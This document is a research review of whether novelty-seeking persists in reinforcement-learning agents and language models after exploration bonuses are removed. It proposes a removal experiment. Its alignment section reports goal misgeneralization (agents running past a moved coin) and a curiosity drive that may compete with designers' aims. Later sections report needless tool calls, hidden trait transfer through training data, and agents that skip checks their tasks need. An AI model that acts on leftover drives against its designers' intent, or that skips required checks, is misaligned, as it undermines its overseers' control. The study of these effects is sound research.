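Any of four reasons may explain why an agent still wanders after its engineers have tried to remove the curiosity bonus. Only one of them, a lasting habit, is novelty-seeking that continues after the reward for it is gone.

| Why the agent explores | After long training with the bonus at exactly zero | Does an agent that never had a bonus do the same? |
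|---|---|---|
| The bonus never reached zero | It stops | No |
| The policy has not yet adapted | It stops | No |
| The habit lasts | It continues | No |
| The task rewards gathering information | It continues | Yes |

It can be hard to tell whether a bonus is still active. Old bonuses may remain in the replay buffer, and an automatic scheme such as EIPO never reduces the bonus weight all the way to zero. Caron and colleagues point out that some bonuses are not guaranteed to shrink as the agent learns a noisy environment.

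In the example of the hallway with two doors, bonuses had raised the storeroom's estimated value to 2, while the left door was worth 1. Suppose the engineers remove the bonus, and each further visit to the storeroom lowers its estimated value by 10%. After seven visits the estimate is 0.96, so the agent starts turning left. The estimate then stays at 0.96 because the agent no longer visits the storeroom. If the reward on the left later drops to 0.9, the agent will go back to the storeroom once it has learned of the change. Testing the agent only on its usual task would miss this leftover effect of the bonus, because its behaviour looks normal until the reward on the left drops.

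An agent that learns action probabilities directly may keep a habit for longer. Its updates make an action more or less likely depending on whether the task reward that follows is above or below average. If a detour doesn't reduce task reward, the updates average out to zero and don't weaken the habit. Discounting discourages the detour only slightly. With γ = 0.99, a ten-step detour on the way to a reward of 1 that is 100 steps away lowers the discounted return by 0.035.

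The habit that a policy could keep also depends on whether it has a memory. Most bonuses come from a count or a predictor that is separate from the policy. Without it, a policy with no memory can't distinguish a new room from one it has already visited. At most, it can keep favouring the kinds of thing that used to earn a bonus, such as doors or far corridors. NGU's bonus rewards places that the agent has not yet visited in the current episode, and a policy with a memory could learn a general rule of seeking out such places, which would work in any building and without the bonus. If novelty-seeking in the strict sense does persist after its reward is removed, it is most likely to do so in agents like these.

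### When the task itself rewards finding out

An agent that never had a bonus can still have good reason to explore. Suppose a familiar door gives a reward of 0.6 every day, and a new door gives either 1 every day or 0 every day, with equal probability. Trying the new door gives 0.5 on average, which is 0.1 less than the familiar door. The agent then knows which door is better and averages 0.8 on every later day, a gain of 0.2 per day. An agent that cares only about task reward should therefore try the new door if it has at least one more day to use what it learns, but not on its last day.

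Rentschler and Roberts (2025), in *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*, trained agents on task reward alone to see whether they would learn to explore in this way. The tasks were a three-armed bandit (three slot machines with different chances of paying out) and Frozen Lake, a small grid with a goal and several holes. The payouts or the map stayed the same for a random number of episodes and then changed. The agent was a language model, Llama 3.2 3B, which they fine-tuned with Q-learning to estimate the value of each action from a record of recent actions, observations and rewards. They collected the training data by acting at random, without using a curiosity-driven policy.

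On the scale below, 0 is a random agent and 1 is an agent that already knows the best choices.

| Average number of episodes before a change | Bandit | Frozen Lake |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.704 | 0.670 |
| 10 | 0.509 | 0.441 |
| 3 | 0.325 | 0.254 |
| 1 | 0.043 | −0.050 |

With an average of 30 episodes, the bandit agent did better than Thompson sampling, a standard exploration method, which scored 0.614. Shortening the agent's memory to 32 tokens cut its score to about zero. Rentschler and Roberts conclude that agents explore without a bonus when the environment repeats itself and they can remember it, but not when either condition fails.

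The scores alone don't support the second half of that conclusion. If the payouts change after every episode, even an agent that never stops exploring will score about zero on the bandit, because nothing it learns is useful. An agent with a very short memory can't use what it finds either. The agents' behaviour on one Frozen Lake map is better evidence. Over ten trials, they spent 9.1% of their steps in holes during the first three episodes and 0.2% from the eighth episode on, so they were learning from early mistakes. Some found the goal early by luck and then stopped exploring, which is how an agent should behave if it explores only to get reward.

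One result makes it harder to tell this kind of exploration from a habit. Rentschler and Roberts expected exploration to vanish when they trained agents to ignore the rewards of later episodes. The agents' Frozen Lake score fell from 0.670 to 0.408, but their bandit score barely changed. Rentschler and Roberts suggest that the network's value estimates vary with the details of its recent history, almost as if it were drawing them at random from the plausible values, which makes the agent try different arms. They support this by showing that the agent's choices differed widely between trials at first and became more uniform later. But each trial started from a different random history, so a purely greedy agent would also have made different choices early on. Whatever the mechanism, an experimenter can't assume that exploration is left over from curiosity just because the agent has no future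 use for the information.

### Behaviour seen while the bonus was still on

The most vivid reports of agents that keep exploring are all about agents still earning a bonus. In *Count-Based Exploration with Neural Density Models*, Ostrovski, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) gave Atari agents a pseudo-count bonus based on a network's estimate of how probable each game screen is. They remarked that these agents seemed to "never stop exploring". They meant that different runs made progress at very different times in training, so the remark describes learning curves and is little evidence about the agents' habits.

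They also described something closer to a habit. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the agent regularly went back to one side of the room with the torch just to "take in the sights", though this earned no points. The bonus explains this well enough, because the network kept learning at a constant rate and so followed the agent's most recent experience, and a change of room always remained a little surprising. Ostrovski and colleagues thought this useful because the small permanent rewards served as milestones for the agent to return to.

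While the bonus was on, agents in Burda and colleagues' RND experiments played with skulls and laser gates, and behaved similarly in *Pitfall!*. Another of their agents, which was rewarded for errors in predicting what came next, ended up stepping back and forth between two rooms. With sticky actions on, it could never predict whether its next step would take it across the boundary, so the bonus there never ran out.

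Experiments with agents trained only on a bonus suggest what happens to a behaviour when it is no longer rewarded. Burda and colleagues found that such agents scored well in *Montezuma's Revenge* while they were interacting with objects, but not consistently, since they had no reason to continue once the interactions became repetitive. In *Is Curiosity All You Need?*, Groth, Wulfmeier and colleagues (2021) followed a simulated robot arm with two cubes through 100,000 episodes, rewarding it only for movements that its model predicted badly. Its behaviours lasted for long periods, then gave way to others as the bonus for them shifted. After about 15,000 episodes the arm preferred the red cube, and after 25,000 it could pick up a cube reliably. At around 40,000 it began carrying cubes out of the workspace, at 70,000 it was balancing them on their edges, and after 80,000 it tried moving both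 at once.

So behaviours learned from a bonus can fade once they stop earning it. In these experiments, though, the agent could always earn a fresh bonus by doing something else. When engineers remove the bonus altogether, only the task reward is left to replace the old behaviour, and that reward may be very rare in the tasks where people use bonuses. Groth and colleagues mention in their introduction that fine-tuning a policy after curious training might leave it biased towards exploration or might overwrite what it had learned, but they did not test which happens.

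### Taking the bonus away

Most studies that come near a true removal test were designed instead to measure whether training with a curiosity bonus gives an agent a head start.

*Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (2017), which introduced the ICM bonus, reports an early example. An agent first trained on curiosity alone in one map of the shooting game *Doom*, and then trained on the reward for reaching a goal in another map with unfamiliar wall textures. It learned faster and earned more reward than an agent that had pursued curiosity and the goal together from scratch. These results cover only learning speed and reward, so they don't show whether the agent still made detours.

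The closest thing to a removal test comes from Campos, Sprechmann and colleagues (2021), in *Coverage as a Principle for Discovering Transferable Behavior in Reinforcement Learning*. They trained agents on NGU's bonus, with no game score, for 16 billion frames of each Atari game. Then they dropped the bonus and trained on the score for up to 5 billion frames, in several ways:

- Some agents kept all the weights of the curious network.
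- Some kept everything except the last layers, which restarted from random weights.
- Some started from a completely new network but could call on a frozen copy of the curious policy, either as an extra action at any step or for longer stretches of exploration.

Agents that kept all their weights did not do well on the games that are hard to explore, whereas agents with access to the frozen copy did. This suggests that the first group had lost their curiosity. Campos and colleagues warn that learning the task can make a network forget its earlier policy, including how to explore, and their result fits that explanation. So does the collapse in scores on *Montezuma's Revenge* when PIES faded the RND bonus to zero.

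Campos and colleagues also measured the share of steps on which agents with the frozen copy chose the extra action, which handed the decision to the curious policy. The share rose early in training, then slowly declined as the agents found more direct ways to score. This measures behaviour after the bonus was removed, but in a new network that had never trained on it. It may also overstate the decline, because an agent could choose the same move the curious policy would make as an ordinary action, which would not be counted.

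Other results from the same study suggest the opposite. On ordinary Atari games, agents with fresh last layers did better than agents that kept all their weights. The team also altered the rules of two games so that the score no longer matched the curious policy's usual behaviour. In one version of *Ms. Pac-Man*, only eating ghosts earned points, and each dot eaten subtracted ten. Here, starting from the curious network often sped up learning at first but led to a lower score in the end. This could be explained by lingering curiosity, by a network that had become worse at learning after 16 billion frames, or by value estimates on the wrong scale, and it isn't possible to tell which from the scores alone.

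Researchers in this area mostly treat lost curiosity as the problem to solve. *Augmenting Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning with Self-Reference* (2023) replays snapshots of old behaviour to the agent so that it does not forget how to explore. *Reward-free Pretraining for Reinforcement Learning via Occupancy Coverage Maximization* (2026) describes behaviour as the main thing its reward-free training passes on to later tasks. *Interesting Object, Curious Agent* (2021) goes furthest by deliberately building curiosity into the task policy, which adds the frozen output of an exploration policy to its own before choosing an action. Where the task network's output favours no action, the agent follows the exploration policy and so keeps seeking novelty, even though its current reward contains no bonus.

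### Early training that lasts and early training that fades

Research on how networks learn over long periods gives reasons to expect either outcome. *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) shows that early training can do lasting damage. An agent collected 100 data points, trained on them for 100,000 updates and then resumed normal training. After almost a million new steps, it still had not recovered. The paper suggests that the damage compounds because an overfitted agent collects worse data and learns even less from it.

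The experiment was deliberately extreme, with a thousand updates for every data point, and it did not involve curiosity. Its lasting effect was an inability to learn the task. But an agent that can't learn properly can't unlearn properly either, so a curious agent might well have stayed curious. In *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem*, Meinert, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) distinguish two opposite failures in agents that keep learning: loss of plasticity, where the effects of earlier learning build up until the agent struggles to learn anything new, and catastrophic forgetting, where new learning destroys useful abilities. Loss of plasticity should make a curious habit last, while catastrophic forgetting should make it disappear.

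Wołczyk, Cupiał and colleagues (2024) show in *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem* how quickly a trained policy can forget. They took a simulated robot arm that could already pull a peg out of a wall and push an object around an obstacle, and gave it a longer task in which those were the last two of four stages. It lost both skills while learning the first two stages. After 100,000 steps, its success rate at pushing around the obstacle had dropped to zero. It later relearned the skill, but with a different policy that gave lower probabilities to the original movements.

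The loss happens because updating the network for one situation also changes its behaviour in others, including those the agent isn't currently meeting. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, for example, an agent that had mastered the later rooms became much worse at them while learning the earlier ones, and did not fully recover when it reached them again. An RND bonus was on during this experiment, so it is evidence about forgetting in general, not about removing a bonus. But if skills that earn task reward can be lost this quickly, novelty-seeking that earns no reward should be lost at least as easily.

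Even when the robot's success rate had reached zero, the network still gave high probabilities to some of the correct movements. A skill can therefore fail without being fully erased, and parts of an exploratory habit could survive in the same way. Meinert and colleagues also describe a stability gap, in which an agent gets much worse at an old task during a transition and later recovers. A curious habit might likewise disappear just after the bonus ends and then return.

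To prevent forgetting, Wołczyk and colleagues penalised the robot for departing from its earlier policy in the situations where that policy had trained, which got it through all four stages 80% of the time. They note that the penalty can stop the agent improving if the earlier policy was poor. It would also preserve any curious behaviour in that policy, even after the bonus is removed.

### Reward as a force that shapes habits

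Some writers on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what their designers intend, have argued on general grounds that dispositions can outlive the rewards that produced them. The best-known version is Alex Turner's 2022 essay, *Reward is not the optimization target*. Turner argues that reward is primarily a signal that changes the network by strengthening whatever computation led to the rewarded action, and that the trained agent need not want reward or even represent it. A robot rewarded for putting away rubbish may develop habits, such as grabbing any rubbish in view, that operate whether or not it is still being rewarded.

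For exploration, this means that a bonus for entering unfamiliar rooms may produce an agent that opens unfamiliar doors. Setting the bonus weight to zero stops the bonus from strengthening that tendency further but does not undo the earlier strengthening. Steven Byrnes raised a related worry about curiosity in the 2022 series *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety*. Byrnes thinks that an AI that learns somewhat as a brain does may need a built-in curiosity drive to become capable, and that the drive may then compete with what its designers want. This worry is mainly about a bonus that stays on, but if Turner is right, switching the bonus off late would not fully resolve it.

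One reply is that the same process works in reverse. If task reward also shapes habits, then training on it will weaken any habit that wastes time or points, and the forgetting experiments suggest that this can happen fast. But this depends on what the later training covers. It won't weaken a detour that wastes neither, or a reaction to things that never appear in training. In 2022, Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained agents on a platform game in which the coin always lay at the far right of the level. When they moved the coin, the agents often ran past it to the right-hand end. The experiment didn't involve removing a reward, but the agents had learned a goal that looked correct as long as the levels stayed the same. Similarly, if an agent finished its training in a familiar building, a preference for new rooms could go unnoticed.

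Another reply is that the argument fits some learners better than others. An agent that plans ahead with an explicit model of its reward will change its plans as soon as the engineers delete the bonus from that model. A Q-learning agent's value estimates still include old bonuses until further visits correct them. Turner's description fits best where the network maps situations directly to actions, as in PPO. We may therefore learn little about one type of agent from removal tests on another.

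### An experiment that would isolate the habit

No study appears to have taken a policy trained with a bonus, trained it further on task reward alone, and then measured whether it still preferred things that were new but useless. The bonus was still in the reward when the mixed agent took detours in DEEP's grid, and also in the frozen-bonus control from Mark's team. The experiment would not be especially difficult, and small environments would be enough.

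It would have two phases, one with a bonus and one without. The task should be easy enough that agents can keep doing it after the bonus ends, or else their skills may collapse as they did in *Montezuma's Revenge*. Between the phases, the experimenter would clear old bonuses from the replay buffer and make sure that the network no longer receives the bonus as an input. At least five groups of agents seem necessary:

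| Group | Phase one | Phase two | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonus removed | Task reward and novelty bonus | Task reward | The agents under test |
| No bonus | Task reward | Task reward | Shows how much exploration the task itself encourages |
| Borrowed bonus | Task reward and another agent's recorded bonuses | Task reward | Shows the effect of extra reward that has nothing to do with novelty |
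| Bonus kept | Task reward and novelty bonus | Task reward and novelty bonus | Shows what a live bonus looks like |
| Curiosity built in | Task reward and novelty bonus | Task reward, with a frozen copy of the curious policy added | Checks that the test can detect leftover curiosity |

At intervals during phase two, the experimenter would freeze a copy of each agent and let it choose between two equally long routes to the same reward, one familiar and one through a room that no agent in any group has seen. Networks can react to unfamiliar images in arbitrary ways, so the experimenter should vary the new rooms widely in appearance and position, and compare each group's choices with those of the group that never had a bonus. The experimenter would then lengthen the new route until the agent takes each route half the time, and measure its curiosity by the number of extra steps. A final test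 could block the familiar route or reduce its reward, to reveal leftover effects of the bonus like the storeroom's 0.96.

Phase two should last at least as long as phase one, with tests throughout, because a single test soon after the change could mistake a fading habit for a lasting one, or a temporary disappearance for a permanent one. If the difference between the groups shrinks to zero, the agents were still adapting, but if it levels off above zero, the habit has persisted without the reward. Running the whole experiment on agents with and without memory would show whether they are seeking novelty or only the sort of place where they used to find it.

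It would also take more runs than is usual in this field. Suppose agents that never had a bonus choose the new room 50% of the time, agents with leftover curiosity choose it 60% of the time, and individual agents in each group vary with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. With 20 agents per group, the difference would be only about twice its standard error. With five per group, as in many of the studies above, the difference would be about equal to its standard error and easy to miss.

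## Exploration rewards in language-model training

Developers often use reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers to teach language models to reason. The model writes several solutions to a maths problem, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the solutions with correct answers more likely. The model is the policy, and each action is the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Researchers have begun adding exploration bonuses to this training. In some cases the model trains first with a bonus and then without one, as a removal test requires.

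### How training on correct answers narrows a model

GRPO, a standard algorithm for this training, compares each solution's reward with the average for the same problem. If every solution is wrong, the rewards are all equal and the problem causes no update. In *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning*, Song, Kempe and Munos (2025) compared models during training with the original models, sampling both equally often. The models in training solved problems faster at first but ended up solving fewer of the training problems. They also gave fewer distinct answers, even to problems they had never solved. Since those problems cause no updates, the loss of variety must have spread from the solved ones.

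Researchers measure breadth with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. In *Instruction-Conditioned Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Self-Distillation to an Unconditioned Policy*, Dilkes, Yazdanpanah and Stein (2026) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model using DAPO, a refinement of GRPO. On competition maths, its pass@1 rose from 8.0% to 10.4%, while its pass@256 fell from 51.2% to 48.3%. A 4-billion-parameter model showed no such drop in pass@256, because training also taught it to finish within the length limit.

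A bonus for unusual solutions could counteract the narrowing, but novelty is hard to measure in long texts. *CDE* tried counting visits to groups of similar solutions, but most solutions landed in the same group or neighbouring ones. Recent methods therefore use other signals, such as the model's own probabilities or the final answer.

### Rewarding the deployed model for exploring

*CDE* rewards a model for writing solutions that it considers improbable. Its simplest bonus is the average of −log(probability) over the tokens in a solution. If every token had a probability of 0.9, the bonus would be about 0.11, and at 0.5 it would be 0.69. The full reward is

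r + ω × min(|r|/κ, α × bonus)

where r is the reward for correctness, ω is the bonus weight, and α and κ set the bonus's scale and upper limit. The limit keeps an unusual wrong answer from earning a positive reward.

The model trained with the bonus is also the one deployed, so the schedule for the bonus weight ω matters. Average accuracy on four maths benchmarks was 48.2% both without a bonus and with a constant weight. It was 48.7% with linear decay, 49.7% with a cosine curve, and 50.6% when the bonus stayed strong early on and then stopped abruptly.

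The constant and abrupt schedules were identical early in training, so comparing them shows what happened when the bonus stopped. The team tracked entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many possible tokens. Entropy kept fluctuating under the constant schedule but became more stable under the abrupt one, so the continuing bonus seems to have caused much of the instability. But entropy doesn't measure whether a model would choose an unfamiliar method over an equally good familiar one, so a preference for novelty could have remained after the bonus stopped.

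With the bonus, the model also remained more confident in its correct solutions than in its wrong ones, whereas in ordinary training it eventually became equally confident in both.

Song and colleagues instead apply the 1/√N count bonus to final answers, where N is the number of times the model has given that answer to that question. Counting is practical because the original models gave fewer than 50 distinct answers per question on average. The team excluded the final answer's tokens from the update to stop a model from collecting bonuses by attaching odd answers to the same reasoning.

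The plain bonus helped models solve more training problems but did not consistently improve test scores. Subtracting a constant from the bonus worked better. With a constant of 0.5, an answer earns a positive bonus until the model has given it four times, and a negative one after that. A second method penalises answers repeated within the current batch, regardless of past answers. Neither method phases out the bonus on a schedule, and both deploy the model trained with it.

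The team counted the distinct answers in batches of eight. On unsolved problems, models averaged 4.81 without a bonus, 4.86 with the count bonus and 5.39 with the repetition penalty. On solved problems, all three averaged about 2.3. The count bonus made almost no difference to variety within a batch because a model can earn it by giving the same rare answer eight times. The repetition penalty increased variety only on problems the model couldn't yet solve, which indicates useful exploration rather than a general preference for novelty, although each figure comes from only two training runs.

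Other recent methods also give exploration bonuses to the model being trained. *ExTra* (2026) rewards novel correct answers at every training step, and *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) adds a diversity bonus with a weight of 0.1 on tasks without checkable answers. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) tested a bonus for retrieving a set of documents that no other attempt in the batch had retrieved, and found a smaller net gain than from training without the bonus. The model trained with the bonus solved four problems that the original model could not, but lost three that the original could solve.

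### Training on groups of attempts, then on single attempts

A model can also learn to vary its attempts without a novelty bonus. In *Pass@k Training for Adaptively Balancing Exploration and Exploitation of Large Reasoning Models*, Chen, Qin and colleagues (2025) reward a whole group of k attempts if at least one is correct. Repeating the same attempt then earns nothing extra, so a model that is unsure of the answer gains by trying different approaches.

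The share of groups that earn the reward is

1 − C(wrong attempts, k) / C(all attempts, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With 32 attempts, four of them correct, and groups of eight, about 70% of groups earn it. Chen, Qin and colleagues calculate each attempt's average credit over all possible groups, which avoids the noise of drawing groups at random.

They then switched the same model to ordinary single-attempt training. The table shows single-attempt accuracy on a set of puzzles.

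| Training | 7-billion-parameter model | 32-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.7% | 10.9% |
| Single attempts | 12.9% | 45.2% |
| Groups of attempts | 17.9% | 44.5% |
| Groups, then single attempts | 30.8% | 46.8% |

The second stage helped the smaller model far more than the larger one. The smaller model improved most on cryptography puzzles, from 14.0% to 96.9%. The larger model reached 95.8% on those puzzles with single-attempt training alone.

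During the group stage, the team found that wrong answers to maze problems became more varied and that entropy on puzzles rose after about 200 steps. For the second stage, they report only accuracy. The smaller model's pass@k rose from 29.8% to 40.6% in that stage, so it could still benefit from repeated attempts. But pass@k also rises when each attempt gets better, so it doesn't show whether the model still varied its approach once variety was no longer rewarded. *Learning to Zoom Efficiently with a Contrastive Curriculum* (2026) similarly recommends training with an intrinsic reward first and then on external reward alone.

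### Training a student on an explorer's solutions

In Punjwani and Goldblum's method, an explorer and a student start from the same checkpoint, and the student is the deployed model. The explorer earns an RND curiosity bonus, computed from the language model's internal activations, but only for correct solutions. The student imitates the explorer's solutions and then trains on correctness alone. In the full method, each student becomes the starting point for the next round's explorers and student, and the explorers' bonus weight falls from 0.75 to 0.25 over four rounds.

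With 300 training updates in total, the 1.7-billion-parameter model averaged 45.6% on five maths benchmarks under DAPO. Adding the bonus directly lowered the average to 45.1%, while one round of separate exploration raised it to 48.9% and the full method raised it to 51.8%.

The direct bonus also pushed scores on tests of general knowledge, logic and following instructions below those of the original model, a loss the student avoided. A maths reward can't detect or repair such losses, because a model can forget a great deal and still answer maths problems. The case for separation is therefore stronger here than in most games, where the score covers nearly everything the agent needs to do.

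Punjwani and Goldblum also measured how many distinct answers the models gave per problem on one benchmark. The original model averaged 8.9 and DAPO 8.5.

| Explorer's bonus weight | Explorer | Student |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12.6 | 9.9 |
| 1.0 | 16.3 | 9.3 |
| 2.0 | 23.6 | 7.9 |

The student never earned a bonus, yet at a moderate bonus weight it gave more varied answers than DAPO, apparently because some of the explorer's variety reached it through the data. A very large weight made the explorer almost three times as varied as the original model, but it made the student less varied than the original. The bonus also tended to make the explorers' reasoning support their final answers less well, though the students mostly did not inherit this fault.

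Dilkes and colleagues separate exploration from deployment within a single model. During training, they add one of five instructions to some prompts, such as a suggestion to look for symmetry. The model then learns to reproduce its correct solutions without the instruction. At 1.7 billion parameters, the method's average accuracy was 25.6%, compared with 24.4% for DAPO, but at 4 billion it was 34.5%, compared with 36.1% for DAPO.

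The trained 1.7-billion-parameter model had a pass@256 of 47.5% when prompted normally and 50.8% with the instructions restored. The shared weights could still produce its broader behaviour, but this depended on the prompt, much as NGU's behaviour depended on the label for its bonus weight. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026) uses an even simpler separation. It gathers human feedback on responses sampled from several likely tokens at each step, then evaluates a policy that always picks the most likely token.

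### What filters remove and imitation carries over

Punjwani and Goldblum discard solutions that are wrong, too long or stuck in a loop, then keep only the shortest remaining solution to each problem. This filtering discourages detours as well as errors. On a benchmark of 30 problems, a student that learned from unfiltered solutions scored 49.8%, and one that learned from filtered solutions scored 52.8%, compared with 50.1% for DAPO. In a single run by Dilkes and colleagues, removing the filter for correct answers left the model 12.9% below DAPO.

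Similar pipelines train agents to use websites. *Go-Browse* (2025) describes earlier methods in which one model explores a site without a specific task and another later labels what the recorded actions achieved. *Explorer* (2025) refines the task description after each action and then uses a verifier to check whether the actions completed it. *WebShaper* (2025) removes recordings with wrong answers, faulty tool calls, invented observations or severe repetition. A recording that reaches the right result after several needless clicks could still pass these checks.

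*AutoSurfer* (2026) shows how imitation can pass on an explorer's habits. In a small test on one website, a model trained on raw exploration completed 11.5% of tasks, compared with 34.6% for a model trained on recordings of an agent carrying out specific tasks. The first model did worse partly because the explorer never scrolled. The explorer didn't need to, since it could discover most of a site's functions from the top of each page, but the model trained on its exploration had no examples of scrolling to learn from when it had to complete tasks.

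*Intelligent Go-Explore* (2024) directs exploration with prompts. A pretrained model chooses which saved state to revisit and what to try there, and judges whether the result is interestingly new. The original Go-Explore used fixed rules for these choices. Prompting does not change the model's weights, so it cannot train a bonus into them, but anyone who trained a student model on the resulting recordings would still have to filter them.

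Filtering visible behaviour may not be enough. In experiments on subliminal learning, a teacher model with some trait, such as a love of cats, writes sequences of numbers, and a student trained on them sometimes acquires the trait. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) describes a version that first removes any visible reference to the trait. According to *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026), the effect is most consistent when teacher and student derive from the same model, as Punjwani and Goldblum's explorers and students do. However, *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to LoRA, a training method that trains a small set of added weights. These experiments did not test whether a student can acquire a preference for novelty this way.

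### Needless tool use

Tool use shows a trained model's habits more directly than answer variety does. In *Incentivizing Self-Learning in Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning*, Kong, Gu and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write proofs with access to a searchable textbook. A correct proof earned a bonus if the model had successfully consulted the book at least once. The bonus weight fell from 1 to 0.25 during training, so the bonus was still active at the end.

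| Training | Correct proofs | Attempts that used the book | Calls per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.5% | 36.9% | 1.5 |
| Correctness only | 74.9% | 6.7% | 0.3 |
| Correctness and bonus | 77.0% | 79.9% | 5.9 |
| Correctness, bonus and tool credit | 79.5% | 58.4% | 3.0 |

The bonus improved accuracy but also increased calls about twentyfold, even though calls after the first successful one earned no extra bonus. In the last version, a frozen copy of the original model judged each call, and training gave less credit to redundant or irrelevant ones. This halved the number of calls and raised accuracy further, so many of the earlier calls were probably unnecessary. Kong and colleagues did not continue training with the bonus set to zero, so their results don't show how long the extra calls would have lasted without it.

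Heavy tool use can arise without an exploration bonus. *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (2026) reports that training on correctness alone raised a 7-billion-parameter model's tool use from 2.2 to 6.8 turns per problem, above the paper's estimate of what the problems reasonably needed. Correctness-only training reduced tool use in Kong's model, so a test that removes the bonus and measures tool use would also need a control group that never had a bonus.

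Some agents need to explore as part of their task. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) alternates training updates for exploration and task completion, then gives the agent time to explore before it acts. Agents trained this way made better use of that time, while most agents trained only on tasks gained little from it or did worse. The comparison measures task success and doesn't show whether the agents stopped exploring once they had learned enough. No study of language models appears to have measured whether an exploration bonus makes the finished model more likely to stray from its task.

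### Agents that keep learning after release

Separating exploration policies from deployed policies assumes that training ends. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position: Deployed Reinforcement Learning should be Continual*, argue that it often shouldn't. They think the best agent will keep learning if it still receives a reliable reward after release and its environment is too complex for it to reach an optimal policy.

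Behdin and colleagues give the example of Cursor Tab, which suggests code to programmers and handles more than 400 million requests a day. Its learning method needs data from the current model, so the developers release a new version, collect users' reactions and train again in cycles of 1.5 to 2 hours. This training reduced the number of suggestions by 21% and made users 28% more likely to accept one. The model that serves users also collects the training data, so there is no separate explorer to discard. Behdin and colleagues don't describe a novelty bonus in this system, but if developers added one, users would receive the exploratory suggestions.

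Behdin and colleagues consider the objection that a fixed policy is safer because engineers can test it thoroughly before release. They reply that a fixed policy becomes less safe as its surroundings change unless people retrain it. They recommend continuous monitoring and a fallback policy that engineers can switch to if the learning agent behaves unexpectedly. A fallback limits how long bad behaviour lasts, but users are still exposed to whatever the agent tries before the switch.

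An agent can also keep learning after its weights are frozen. *Learning on the Job* (2026) studies agents that do this using feedback on their ordinary work. Freezing an agent's weights therefore doesn't guarantee that it will behave as it did in testing. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (2026) compares learning through stored context with learning through weight updates. It finds that retained experience reduces repeated exploration but can also lead agents to skip checks that the current task needs.
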